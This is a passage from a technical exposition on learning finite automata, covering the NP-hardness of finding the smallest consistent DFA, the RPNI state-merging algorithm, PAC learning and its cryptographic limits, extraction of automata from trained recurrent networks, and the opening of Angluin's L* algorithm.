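The first-consistent learner is also impractically slow. There are about 10^23 ways to fill in a ten-state transition table over {0, 1} and mark the accepting states. Avoiding enumeration doesn't remove the difficulty, since Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with given labelled strings is NP-hard.

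If the network's language is not regular, every DFA misclassifies some string, so the informant eventually rules out each guess and the learner never settles on one.

### Generating instead of identifying

Producing new valid strings is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's text but ask the learner only for a string it hasn't yet seen, and it succeeds if from some point on all its strings belong to the target. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable class of infinite languages. If the candidates are 1* and all binary strings, a string of 1s longer than any seen so far is always valid. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general method, the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from the last candidate it has considered. Eventually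 the target joins the chain, and everything after it is a subset of the target, so the output can become very narrow. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for any class that is not identifiable from text, no generator that writes one token at a time can always end up covering exactly the unseen strings of the target. A network can therefore learn to write valid strings from examples that don't determine the language.

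The theorem also puts no limit on how long the algorithm may search for its next string. In *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used a random function to construct a family of languages in which a hidden key determines each language. A generator with unlimited computation makes no mistakes on any of them, but one that may look up the function only polynomially many times per output makes a number of mistakes exponential in the key's length on some target. The family is artificial, and they leave open whether natural classes of languages are hard in the same way.

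## Finding the smallest automaton consistent with labelled strings

Gold's informant eventually labels every string, but running a classifier on a finite collection of strings gives only two finite sets, the strings it accepted and the strings it rejected. The minimum consistent DFA problem is to find a DFA with the fewest states that accepts every string in the first set and rejects every string in the second. The DFA may accept or reject any other string.

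It is trivial to find some DFA that fits the labelled strings. A prefix tree has one state for every prefix of the given strings, an arrow from each prefix to each of its one-symbol extensions, and a dead state for everything that leaves the tree. If the states for the accepted strings are marked as accepting, the tree reproduces all the labels and rejects every unlabelled string, so it has only memorised the data. A DFA with fewer states must send different prefixes to the same state, and this reuse makes it generalise.

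The smallest consistent DFA is also the easiest to read. If all the labels are correct for some regular language whose minimal DFA has n states, that DFA fits them, so the smallest consistent DFA has at most n states. Its size is therefore a lower bound on n.

### Five strings from the mod-3 language

Suppose the accepted strings are λ, 0 and 111 and the rejected strings are 1 and 11. The prefix tree has five nodes and a dead state, so six states in all. Merging equivalent states removes only one state, because minimisation has to preserve the tree's language, which contains only the three accepted strings.

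Two states are too few. The start state must accept, since λ is in the language, and 1 must lead to the other state, which rejects. The string 11 is also rejected, so the automaton must stay in the rejecting state when it reads another 1. But then 111 also ends there, although it is labelled as accepted.

Three states are enough, and the argument fixes most of the machine. The 1s must cycle through all three states, and a 0 in the start state must lead back to the start state. The labels don't determine where a 0 leads from the other two states. There are three choices for each, so nine three-state machines fit, including the mod-3 machine. Two more accepted strings, 1011 and 1101, rule out the other eight.

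Changing one of the five labels, that of 111, to "rejected" reduces the smallest consistent automaton from three states to two, because the rejecting state can then loop on 1. Two automata of this size fit the labels, and neither counts to three. One accepts only strings without a 1, and the other accepts λ and every string that ends in 0.

### How hard the problem is

Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labelled strings is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, including thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, that is, that P ≠ NP.

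The difficulty comes from missing labels. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the data include every string up to some length. Dana Angluin showed in 1978 that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of those strings is missing. The algorithm for complete data is polynomial in the size of the data, but over a binary alphabet that size roughly doubles with each extra symbol of length.

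Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) pointed out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that the 1978 proofs by Gold and Angluin do not directly establish hardness for DFAs. Both proofs use Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions instead of states and can be smaller. For example, a Mealy machine needs one state for the binary strings that end in 0, while a DFA needs two. They also found that two published adaptations to DFAs over a binary alphabet fail. For one of them, they gave a 12-state DFA that fits the data built from an unsatisfiable formula, which the proof requires to be impossible. They then supplied a correct proof, though a stronger theorem from 1993 had already established hardness for DFAs over two letters.

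### A graph-colouring problem in disguise

*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) gives a slightly modified version of a short reduction by Chenyi Zhang that shows why finding the smallest automaton is hard. The reduction starts from graph colouring, the problem of giving each point of a network one of K colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Graph colouring is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP.

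Take four points in a row, A–B–C–D, and call the three links x, y and z. The alphabet has one symbol for each point and one for each link. The labelled strings are as follows, with a dash where there is no label:

| Prefix | Ending λ | Ending x (link A–B) | Ending y (link B–C) | Ending z (link C–D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | – | – |
| B | no | no | yes | – |
| C | no | – | no | yes |
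| D | no | – | – | no |

The empty string is accepted. Two linked points get opposite labels in their link's column, so they must lead to different states. Unlinked points have no conflicting labels and may share a state. A consistent DFA with K + 1 states, one for each colour plus the accepting start state, therefore exists exactly when K colours are enough.

The row of four needs two colours, one for A and C and another for B and D, so the smallest DFA has three states. But the table also permits merging A with D. If an algorithm makes that merge first, B and C each conflict with the merged state and with each other, so the algorithm ends with four states.

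In the Myhill–Nerode section, every cell of the same kind of table was filled in, so rows that agreed everywhere fell into distinct groups. Compatible rows don't always form such groups when the table has blanks. D is compatible with both A and B, but A and B are incompatible with each other, so the learner has to choose which one to merge D with. A choice that looks harmless can turn out to be wrong many merges later.

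This version uses a new symbol for every point and link, but Dumitru and colleagues obtain the same hardness over a binary alphabet. They write the symbols in binary and put a long run of 0s in the middle of each string, so that the automaton can save many states only by merging those runs. They also show that the problem remains NP-complete when the data consist of all the prefixes of a single binary string, each labelled. This case matters for recurrent networks that output a label after every symbol, because one pass over a long input produces exactly such data.

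According to Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993), Angluin showed that deciding whether a DFA fits the data is NP-hard even for DFAs with two states. The alphabet has to grow for this to hold, because over two symbols there are only 16 two-state transition tables to try. Over s symbols there are 4^s, and a language model's vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens.

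### Settling for a machine that is nearly smallest

Pitt and Warmuth proved that if P ≠ NP, then for every constant k, any polynomial-time algorithm fails on some samples to find a consistent machine with fewer than opt^k states, where opt is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine with at most twice the minimum number of states, or even at most its square. The result holds over a two-letter alphabet, and it still holds if the algorithm may output a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression, which can be far more compact than a DFA.

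Their theorem states the hardness of approximation relative to the size of the smallest consistent DFA. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) gives a bound in terms of m, the total number of bits in the sample. For every constant ε > 0, it proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish samples consistent with some DFA of m^ε states from samples for which every consistent DFA has at least m^(1−ε) states. With ε = 0.1 and a million bits, these sizes are about 4 and 250,000 states, though the theorem concerns growth, so the numbers only convey the scale. The best earlier hardness factor was roughly the fourteenth root of m.

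The new bound is essentially the strongest possible, because the prefix tree never has many more than m states. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than memorising the sample. It also follows that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn DFAs if it must output a DFA, unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Ruling out efficient learners that may output any kind of predictor requires stronger, cryptographic assumptions.

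A good approximation may still be possible when the data come from a single run. Dumitru and colleagues extend the inapproximability result to samples made of all the prefixes of several strings, but their construction for a single string can't rule out even a factor-of-two approximation, and they leave the question open.

### State merging

These theorems all concern worst-case samples, so they don't rule out an algorithm that runs quickly on every sample and finds the right machine on the good ones. The standard example is RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992.

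1. Build the prefix tree of the accepted strings. Keep the start state.
2. Take the next tree state that a kept state leads to, in order of length and then alphabetically.
3. Try merging it with each kept state in turn. If a merge gives some state two arrows for the same symbol, merge their targets too, and repeat until the machine is deterministic.
4. Undo the merge if the machine now accepts a rejected string. Otherwise accept it and go back to step 2.
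5. If no merge works, keep the state as a new one and go back to step 2.

On the seven strings from the mod-3 example (λ, 0, 111, 1011 and 1101 accepted, 1 and 11 rejected), the run goes like this:

| Tree state | Merge with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | fits, merge |
| 1 | λ | accepts 1, so keep 1 as a new state |
| 10 | λ | accepts 11 |
| 10 | 1 | fits, merge |
| 11 | λ | accepts 11 |
| 11 | 1 | accepts 1, so keep 11 as a new state |
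| 110 | λ | accepts 1 |
| 110 | 1 | accepts 11 |
| 110 | 11 | fits, merge |
| 111 | λ | fits, merge |

RPNI returns the mod-3 machine. It never undoes a merge it has accepted, so it tries at most as many merges as the number of tree states times the number of kept states, and it checks each one with a pass over the rejected strings. Never undoing a merge makes RPNI fast, but can also prevent it from finding the smallest machine.

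Without 1011 and 1101, RPNI still returns a machine that fits the remaining strings, but it is the wrong machine. Only those two strings showed where a 0 should lead after one or two 1s. Without them, the machine has no transition for such a 0, so it rejects any string containing one and accepts only strings built from the blocks 0 and 111.

### What a characteristic sample contains

A characteristic sample for a language and an algorithm is a finite set of correctly labelled strings from which the algorithm infers that language. *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (Angluin and Fisman, 2024) also requires the algorithm to infer the language from every larger correctly labelled set that includes the sample. The seven strings above are a characteristic sample for RPNI and the mod-3 language, because every wrong merge that RPNI tries contradicts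 one of their labels, and more labels can't remove a contradiction.

A general recipe works for any regular language. For each state of the smallest DFA, leaving out a dead state if there is one, take the first string that reaches it, in order of length and then alphabetically. For mod-3 these access strings are λ, 1 and 11. Then extend each by every symbol, which adds 0, 10, 110 and 111. The sample must contain two kinds of evidence:

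- For each access string and each extension that can still lead to acceptance, an accepted string that begins with it. This ensures that the prefix tree includes every transition.
- For each access string and each access string or extension that leads to a different state, two strings with the same ending and opposite labels. This ensures that RPNI rejects the wrong merge.

For mod-3, the recipe produces the seven strings and three more rejected ones, 10, 101 and 110, which turn out to be unnecessary.

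For an automaton with n states and s symbols, a sample of (2n + 1)(sn + 1) strings is enough. There are at most sn + 1 access strings and extensions. The first condition requires one string for each, and the second requires two strings for each of at most n(sn + 1) pairs. No string needs more than 2n − 1 symbols, since an access string has at most n − 1, an extension adds one, and an ending that completes it or separates two states adds at most n − 1. The total length therefore grows at most with the cube of n. For the earlier classifier with n = 118, the bound is about 56,000 strings, whereas a table of every ending that might matter would have about 10^35 columns.

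*Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* states that RPNI always returns a consistent DFA in polynomial time, and returns the smallest DFA for the language once the sample is characteristic. Other merging algorithms need their own characteristic samples, because the order of merges matters. García Gómez, López Rodríguez and Vázquez-De-Parga Andrade (2012) studied how that order affects whether a polynomial amount of data suffices, and proved a sufficient condition for a characteristic sample to exist. Many practical algorithms use the data to choose the order, first trying the merges that the most labels support.

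Polynomial-time algorithms can find the smallest DFA when the sample contains enough of the right evidence, which does not conflict with NP-hardness. The sample built from the row of four points has a smallest DFA, but its blanks leave too little evidence to guide an algorithm to it. A learner cannot readily check whether a sample has enough evidence, because the procedure for building such a sample starts from the automaton the learner is trying to find.

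### Exact solvers

When the sample is not characteristic, finding the smallest machine requires a search. Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer published a widely used approach in 2010. It translates the question of whether k states are enough into a propositional formula and gives the formula to a general-purpose satisfiability solver, starting with a small k and increasing it until the formula is satisfiable. The translation treats the states of the prefix tree as points to colour, similar to the reduction above but in the opposite direction.

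The formula needs a variable for each pair of a tree state and an automaton state, and a clause for each tree arrow and each pair of automaton states. A prefix tree with 10,000 states gives about 200,000 variables and four million clauses when k = 20, and about a million variables and 100 million clauses when k = 100. The states of each automaton can also be named in k! ways, so a practical encoding must add constraints that exclude most of the duplicates. Exact search is therefore practical only for targets with perhaps tens of states. Some tools first merge some states greedily and solve only what remains, which handles larger samples but no longer guarantees the smallest automaton.

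### A network as the labeller

A person with a classifier can label any string, so the only obstacle to building a characteristic sample is not knowing which strings belong in it. De la Higuera (1997), in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, showed that having characteristic samples of polynomial size corresponds to a form of teachability, in which a helpful teacher who knows the target picks the examples. The classifier only labels the strings it is given, so it does not replace this teacher.

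If the target automaton is known to have at most N states, labelling every string of up to 2N − 1 symbols is enough to identify it, because these strings always include a characteristic sample. Over a binary alphabet, that means 63 strings for N = 3, about a million for N = 10 and about 1.1 trillion for N = 20. Over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even N = 3 requires about 10^25 strings. Angluin's L* algorithm avoids most of this work by choosing each string based on earlier answers.

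Random strings are easier to generate but can miss whole parts of the machine. For example, suppose a classifier accepts exactly the strings that contain twenty 1s in a row, a language that needs 21 states. It accepts a random 30-bit string with a probability of about 1 in 175,000. In a sample of 10,000 such strings, there is a 94% chance that it rejects them all, in which case the smallest consistent DFA has a single state and rejects everything.

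In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) applied state merging to trained recurrent networks. They tested it on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven small regular languages over two letters. The sixth, which is close to the mod-3 language, contains the strings whose numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by three. They sampled strings of ten symbols and had the network label every prefix. With 300 strings, they recovered the correct DFA for the first six languages in every run and for the seventh in three runs out of five.

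These conditions were favourable because the targets had at most four states and the networks had reached 100% accuracy on longer held-out strings, so the intended language was almost certainly the network's language too. The method merged two tree states only if the network classified both the same way and its internal state vectors at those points had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The similarity condition partly compensates for missing labels, because it can keep two prefixes apart even when their labels don't conflict. Its effect depends on the threshold and on training. On one language, a threshold of 0.5 merged so many states that the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string. For the sixth language, a network trained for 20 epochs yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings than the same network after two epochs, even though both were perfectly accurate on the development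 set.

Few networks label every string correctly, and a single wrong label can make the inferred automaton much less accurate. Suppose RPNI is run on the seven strings with labels from the earlier network, which wrongly rejects 1101 and is otherwise right about mod-3. The accepted strings are now λ, 0, 111 and 1011. RPNI decides correctly on every merge it tries, but no accepted string has a 0 after two 1s, so the final machine has no transition for that 0. Of the 349,525 strings of 20 symbols in the mod-3 language, the machine accepts 31,572 and wrongly rejects the other 91%.

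The result is also wrong about the network, which accepts those strings. The network's language, mod-3 without the string 1101, needs eight states, the usual three plus five to track a string that has matched 1101 so far. A characteristic sample for this language exists, and RPNI would infer the eight-state machine from it, but the seven strings are too few.

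## Approximate learning from random examples and its cryptographic barrier

The classifier that looks for twenty 1s in a row rejects nearly every random 30-bit string, so a learner that sees 10,000 of them usually ends up with a one-state machine that rejects everything. This machine is useless as a description of the language, but it misclassifies only about one in 175,000 random 30-bit strings. It meets the standard of success that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires only good predictions on strings like those in the sample.

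### The definition

Write the target language as a function f that gives 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. The learner knows a class of candidate targets, for example all languages with at most n states, but not which of them it faces. It receives strings drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, each with its label, and outputs a hypothesis h, which is any rule for labelling strings. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh string from the same distribution:

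error(h) = Pr[h(w) ≠ f(w)], with w drawn from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every target in the class, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, its output satisfies

Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the random sample. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition needs both tolerances. A sample may never include some very rare strings, so the learner can't avoid a small error ε, and an unlucky sample may be unrepresentative, so it can't avoid a small chance of failure δ. An efficient PAC learner must also run in time polynomial in n, the length of the strings, 1/ε and 1/δ, and its hypothesis must be quick to evaluate.

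The error depends on D. The earlier classifier is right about the mod-3 language up to 40 symbols and rejects everything longer, so its own language needs 118 states. If D produces only strings of up to 40 symbols, the three-state machine still has zero error. If D instead gives a tenth of its probability to random strings of more than 40 symbols, the machine wrongly accepts about a third of those, and its error is about 3%.

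### How many strings are enough

Suppose the learner has a finite set H of hypotheses and outputs any member that agrees with every label in the sample. A hypothesis whose error exceeds ε agrees with one random label with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

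m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For DFAs with n states over s symbols, there are n^(sn) transition tables and 2^n ways to mark the accepting states, so ln|H| = sn·ln n + n·ln 2. With ten states and two symbols this is about 53. For ε = δ = 0.01 the bound is then 100 × (53 + 4.6), or about 5,800 strings. The same calculation gives the following sample sizes for other machines:

| States | Symbols | Strings needed for ε = δ = 0.01 |
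|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 2 | 5,800 |
| 118 | 2 | 121,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 230 million |

The last row uses an alphabet the size of a language model's vocabulary, so the transition table alone has a million entries. Even there, the number of strings grows roughly in proportion to the size of the transition table, while the number of candidate machines grows exponentially.

The derivation does not assume that f belongs to H. If someone labels 5,800 random strings with a trained network and finds a ten-state DFA that agrees with all of them, the bound applies whether or not the network's language is regular. It requires only that the strings are drawn independently from one distribution and that the network always gives the same string the same label. The assumption that the target has at most ten states guarantees only that a consistent ten-state DFA exists. Without it there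 may be none, and the learner has to look for the ten-state DFA that disagrees with the fewest labels, which is agnostic learning.

Finding the consistent machine takes the most computation. At a billion machines per second, trying all 10^23 ten-state machines would take about three million years. Satisfiability solvers do far better at this size but also become impractical as n grows. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn even a much richer class, the Boolean circuits of polynomial size, if the learner may take exponential time. Random examples therefore contain enough information to learn DFAs, so any obstacle must be computational.

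### Why NP-hardness does not settle the matter

The NP-hardness of finding a smallest consistent DFA limits learners that must output a DFA. A learner that may output any kind of hypothesis could still succeed, and for some classes this freedom makes efficient learning possible. One such class is formulas made of two AND-terms joined by OR, such as (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4). Learning these is NP-hard if the output must have the same form. But each of them is equivalent to an AND of two-variable OR-clauses, which for this example is (x1 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x4) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4). An algorithm can learn in that form in polynomial time by starting with all possible two-variable clauses and deleting each one that an accepted example violates.

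So some other kind of predictor, perhaps a neural network, might have been able to learn every small DFA's language efficiently from random examples. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) showed that such a learner would break widely used encryption.

### From a decryption key to a small automaton

In the RSA encryption system, the receiver picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N along with an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number x as y = x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The receiver recovers x by computing y^d mod N, where d is a secret exponent. Computing d is easy for someone who knows p and q, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover x without them.

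For example, p = 3 and q = 11 give N = 33, and the encryption exponent e = 3 has the matching decryption exponent d = 7. The number 5 encrypts to 5^3 mod 33 = 26, which decrypts to 26^7 mod 33 = 5.

An eavesdropper who knows only N and e can produce as many labelled examples as she likes. She picks a random x, encrypts it as y, and records y with the last binary digit of x. The function to be learned decrypts y and returns that digit. If a learner could use these examples to predict the digit for new values of y even slightly better than a coin toss, the eavesdropper could recover whole messages, because Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that guessing the last digit with a slight advantage is as hard as inverting RSA.

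Kearns and Valiant must still show that a small DFA can compute the digit. They do so in two steps, each of which moves computation from the DFA to the input.

Raising y to a huge power takes a long chain of squarings. Kearns and Valiant include the results of the squarings in the example itself, so the input consists of y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N, followed by N and e. A circuit then only has to multiply the right powers together. In the toy case d = 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, so it multiplies the first three powers, 26, 16 and 25, to get 5 modulo 33. A circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can do this multiplication, and such a circuit is equivalent to a Boolean formula of polynomial size. The extra numbers don't help the eavesdropper, since she can compute them herself, but they make the examples long. With two 1,024-bit primes, an example has about 4.2 million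 bits.

A DFA reads its input once, from left to right, but a formula may need the bits in any order. A 1988 reduction by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth handles this by repeating the input many times. For the formula (x3 AND x1) OR x2 and the input 101, the DFA reads the string 101101101. It skips to the third bit of the first copy, which is x3. Because x3 is 1, it checks x1 in the second copy, finds a 1, and will accept at the end of the string. If x3 had been 0, it would have checked x2 next. The DFA's state needs to record only its position in the string and which bit to check next, so the number of states is polynomial in the input length and the number of checks.

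Someone who knows p and q can therefore write down a polynomial-size DFA for the decryption digit, and by the sample bound a polynomial number of examples nearly determines it. An efficient learner that worked for every small DFA and every distribution would find a good predictor from the eavesdropper's examples, which would let her read other people's messages. If RSA is secure, no such learner exists.

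The eavesdropper needs only a program that returns a guess, so the result holds for any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, including a decision tree, a transformer or a recurrent network. The same barrier limits both extracting automata from random labelled strings and training networks on them. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) extends it to learners that also receive next-symbol labels.

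This conclusion depends on the assumption behind it. Kearns and Valiant also derive it from the hardness of two related problems, factoring certain products of two primes and recognising squares modulo such a product. A large quantum computer could solve all three problems with the factoring algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. However, a 2016 result shows that DFAs are also hard to learn if it is hard to prove that random logical formulas have no solution, an assumption from outside number theory.

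### Uniformly random strings

In Kearns and Valiant's hard examples, every string encodes a ciphertext and its powers, repeated many times. A uniformly random string would almost never have this form. In 1989 Leonard Pitt asked whether DFAs are learnable when the strings are uniformly random. The question stayed open until 2021, when Daniely and Vardi's *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* gave a negative answer under a different assumption.

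The assumption concerns a way of stretching a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The seed, say 101100, is secret, but a list of randomly chosen groups of positions, such as (1, 3, 6) and (2, 4, 5), is public. Each output bit comes from applying one fixed rule to the seed bits at one group of positions. If the rule is majority, the first group has bits 1, 1, 0 and gives 1, while the second has bits 0, 1, 0 and gives 0. Daniely and Vardi assume that for any fixed power s > 1, some rule on a constant number of bits stretches seeds of length r to outputs of length r^s that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from coin tosses. Some rules are insecure. If the rule adds the bits modulo 2, for example, an attacker can find the seed by solving linear equations. A proposed rule that combines such a sum with a majority vote over other bits had withstood all known attacks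 when they wrote, but their theorem on DFAs needs only that some suitable rule exists.

Each group serves as an example, and its output bit is the label. Someone who knows the seed can build a small DFA that computes the labels, so a learner for small DFAs would produce a hypothesis that predicts the labels of unseen groups better than chance. No hypothesis could do this if the labels were real coin tosses. Testing the hypothesis would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which is assumed to be impossible. To make the strings uniformly random, the general method draws them uniformly and replaces any string that encodes a group with the encoding of the next group on the list, along with that group's label.

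The theorem rules out any efficient algorithm that gains even a slight advantage over guessing on strings of ℓ random bits and DFAs with ℓ^c states, where c can be any positive constant. When a learner must work for every distribution, a method called boosting turns a slight advantage into high accuracy, so ruling out accurate learners also rules out slightly successful ones. Boosting changes the distribution as it runs, so it does not work when the distribution is fixed, and Daniely and Vardi had to rule out the slight advantage directly.

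All these theorems are about families in which the automaton grows with the length of the strings. They do not rule out learning the mod-3 language, because a learner can try all 5,832 three-state machines over two symbols.

### Machines picked at random

A result that some small DFAs are hard to learn does not show how common the hard ones are. One way to study this is to choose the machine at random. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) reports that Freund and colleagues showed in 1997 that DFAs are learnable when an adversary may choose all the transitions but coin tosses decide which states accept. All strings of the same length must be equally likely. Random labels help because two different states can then be distinguished by a short ending, while Kearns and Valiant's machine gives no answer until the end of a very long string.

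If the transitions are also random, it is not known whether the machines are hard to learn, despite the title of Kontorovich's paper. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) still lists proving that they are as an open problem. *Diameter and Stationary Distribution of Random r-out Digraphs* (2015) mentions evidence that random machines may not be efficiently learnable when the strings can come from any distribution, and raises uniformly random strings as the natural next case.

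Restricting the machine can also help a little. One restriction allows only a few states at each position in the string but lets the transitions change from one position to the next. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* reports a 1995 result that machines with two states per position are efficiently learnable. With three states per position, learning is at least as hard as learning arbitrary ORs of AND-terms, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The mod-3 machine belongs to this three-state class, but it is a particularly simple member because its transitions never change.

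### What membership queries change

A person who has a classifier can get a label for any string they choose, which removes the barrier for DFAs. Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns a DFA in polynomial time from membership and equivalence queries, and random examples can replace the equivalence queries. Kearns and Valiant remark that this result and the hardness result together show that membership queries add to a learner's power, if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

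The RSA argument fails here because the eavesdropper must now answer the learner's questions, and she can't. A learner might ask about a string whose copies differ, with one ciphertext in the first copy and another in the second. A small DFA cannot detect the mismatch, because comparing two copies of ℓ bits would take about 2^ℓ states. It therefore processes the string as if the copies matched, and its output depends on the secret key. Someone with black-box access to the DFA can get these outputs by querying it and use them to work out its states.

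The barrier returns for slightly richer machines. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1995) considers, among others, intersections of DFAs, which accept a string only if every DFA on a list accepts it. Such a list can check that all the copies match, using one small DFA for each bit position. It rejects every mismatched string, so the eavesdropper can answer those queries "no" without the key. A query about a properly formed string amounts to asking for the decryption of a message of the learner's choice. Under the same assumptions that Kearns and Valiant used, there are encryption systems that stay secure even if an attacker can make such requests beforehand.

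As a result, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections or unions of DFAs, or nondeterministic automata, even with membership queries. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves on the same symbol, and it accepts if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. All these devices recognise only regular languages, so an equivalent DFA always exists, but it may be exponentially larger. For example, a DFA needs 1,024 states to recognise the binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, while a nondeterministic automaton needs only 11, because it can guess where the last ten symbols begin. Angluin's algorithm is efficient relative to the size of the DFA, but no algorithm can always be efficient relative to the size of the shorter description.

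Queries guarantee even less when the black box is an arbitrary network. Servedio describes a result by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold about circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a neuron with equal weights and a threshold. If factoring is hard, circuits only five layers deep can compute functions that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones, even if it can query them on any input. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn some small networks from their answers. Efficient extraction needs the network's language to have a small DFA, which query access does not guarantee.

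### Does a successful training run escape the worst case?

It is tempting to dismiss these theorems when the black box is a network that someone has already trained successfully. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer trained the network on labelled strings from a regular language, and it predicts the labels of fresh strings well.
2. If the language were one of the cryptographic hard cases, no efficient training method could have achieved this.
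3. So this language, with this distribution of strings, was not a hard case for the training method.
4. So the theorems are no reason to expect trouble when extracting an automaton from the network.

The second step holds if the developer trained the network only on random strings and their labels. A developer who knows the RSA key could instead train the network on the intermediate steps of decryption, or set the weights by hand. Kearns and Valiant show that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the decryption digit, so a shallow network could too. A user who had only random strings and the network's labels would then face the full barrier.

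If the developer used only labelled strings, the third step is sound, provided that "hard case" means hard for the training method used. No single language is hard for every method, since a program that always prints the right DFA learns it. The step can also be tested directly by training a second network on fresh strings labelled by the first. If the first network disagrees with the intended language on 1% of strings and the second disagrees with the first on another 1%, the second is wrong about the intended language on at most 2%. The second run will probably succeed too, because its labels are almost the same as those in the original run.

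But the fourth step fails, because the second network is no easier to read than the first. The first network already predicts its own labels perfectly, so the difficulty in extraction is finding a small automaton, and a successful training run doesn't show that one exists. For example, take the language of strings whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. A learner given random examples soon finds the one position that always matches the label, so the language is very easy to predict, but its smallest DFA has 1,048,576 states. Even if a small DFA exists, finding it from random labelled strings is the smallest-automaton problem, which is NP-hard in general, however easy prediction is.

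Success in training also applies only to the distribution of the training strings. The email-address network had a perfect test score, yet it wrongly accepted strings that an extraction method chose. State merging recovered the Tomita languages in nearly every run, but these languages need at most five states, counting the dead state, so the result doesn't show how extraction scales.

No known theorem covers the languages that trained networks typically learn. The hardness results show that hard cases exist, and the results on random DFAs concern machines generated by coin tosses, which is not how training selects a network. Marzouk treats extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can label strings with the network and also has a reference language model, and derives bounds on the number of samples needed. The reference model gives the learner a more realistic source of strings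 than an arbitrary distribution. However, a sample bound does not limit the time needed to find the automaton, and whether gradient descent tends to produce networks for which this is quick remains an empirical question.

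## Learning by asking: Angluin's teacher and the L* algorithm

Random labelled strings can contain enough information to determine a small DFA, but finding that DFA can still be computationally infeasible. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that the search becomes easy if the learner can choose which strings to have labelled and submit its guesses at the DFA for checking. Her algorithm, L*, is the basis of most later work on extracting automata from networks.

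### The minimally adequate teacher

The learner knows the alphabet, and the teacher knows a regular language L over it. Angluin's minimally adequate teacher truthfully answers membership queries and equivalence queries. When it rejects a DFA, it must return a counterexample, but it may choose any counterexample, including one far longer than necessary. Unlike Gold's learner, which can never confirm that its current guess is right, this learner can stop as soon as the teacher confirms a DFA.

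Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, place L* in a "Goldilocks zone" because neither membership queries nor equivalence queries alone are enough to learn DFAs with polynomially many questions. Membership queries alone fail because a DFA may accept only one long string, which the learner would have to guess. It is harder to prove that equivalence queries alone fail.

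### The observation table

L* stores the teacher's answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each ending, like the one in the Myhill–Nerode section. Some of the prefixes are access strings, which will become the states of the hypothesis. The others are extensions, which add one symbol to an access string and show where the transitions lead. The table must have two properties before the learner can build a DFA from it.

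The table is closed if every extension has the same row as some access string. If an extension's row matches no access string's row, a transition leads to a state missing from the table, and the learner makes that extension an access string.

The table is consistent if any two access strings with the same row still have the same row after the same symbol is appended to both. Suppose x and y have the same row but xa and ya differ in the column for an ending e. Then the ending ae separates x from y, so the learner adds ae as a new column.

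A closed and consistent table defines a DFA with one state for each distinct row among the access strings. The start state is the row of λ, and a state accepts if its row has "yes" under the ending λ. On symbol a, the DFA moves from the row of x to the row of xa. Closedness ensures that this row belongs to a state, and consistency ensures that the move doesn't depend on which x the learner picks. The algorithm is then a loop:

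1. Start with λ as the only access string and the only ending, and fill the table with membership queries.
2. Repair the table until it is closed and consistent.
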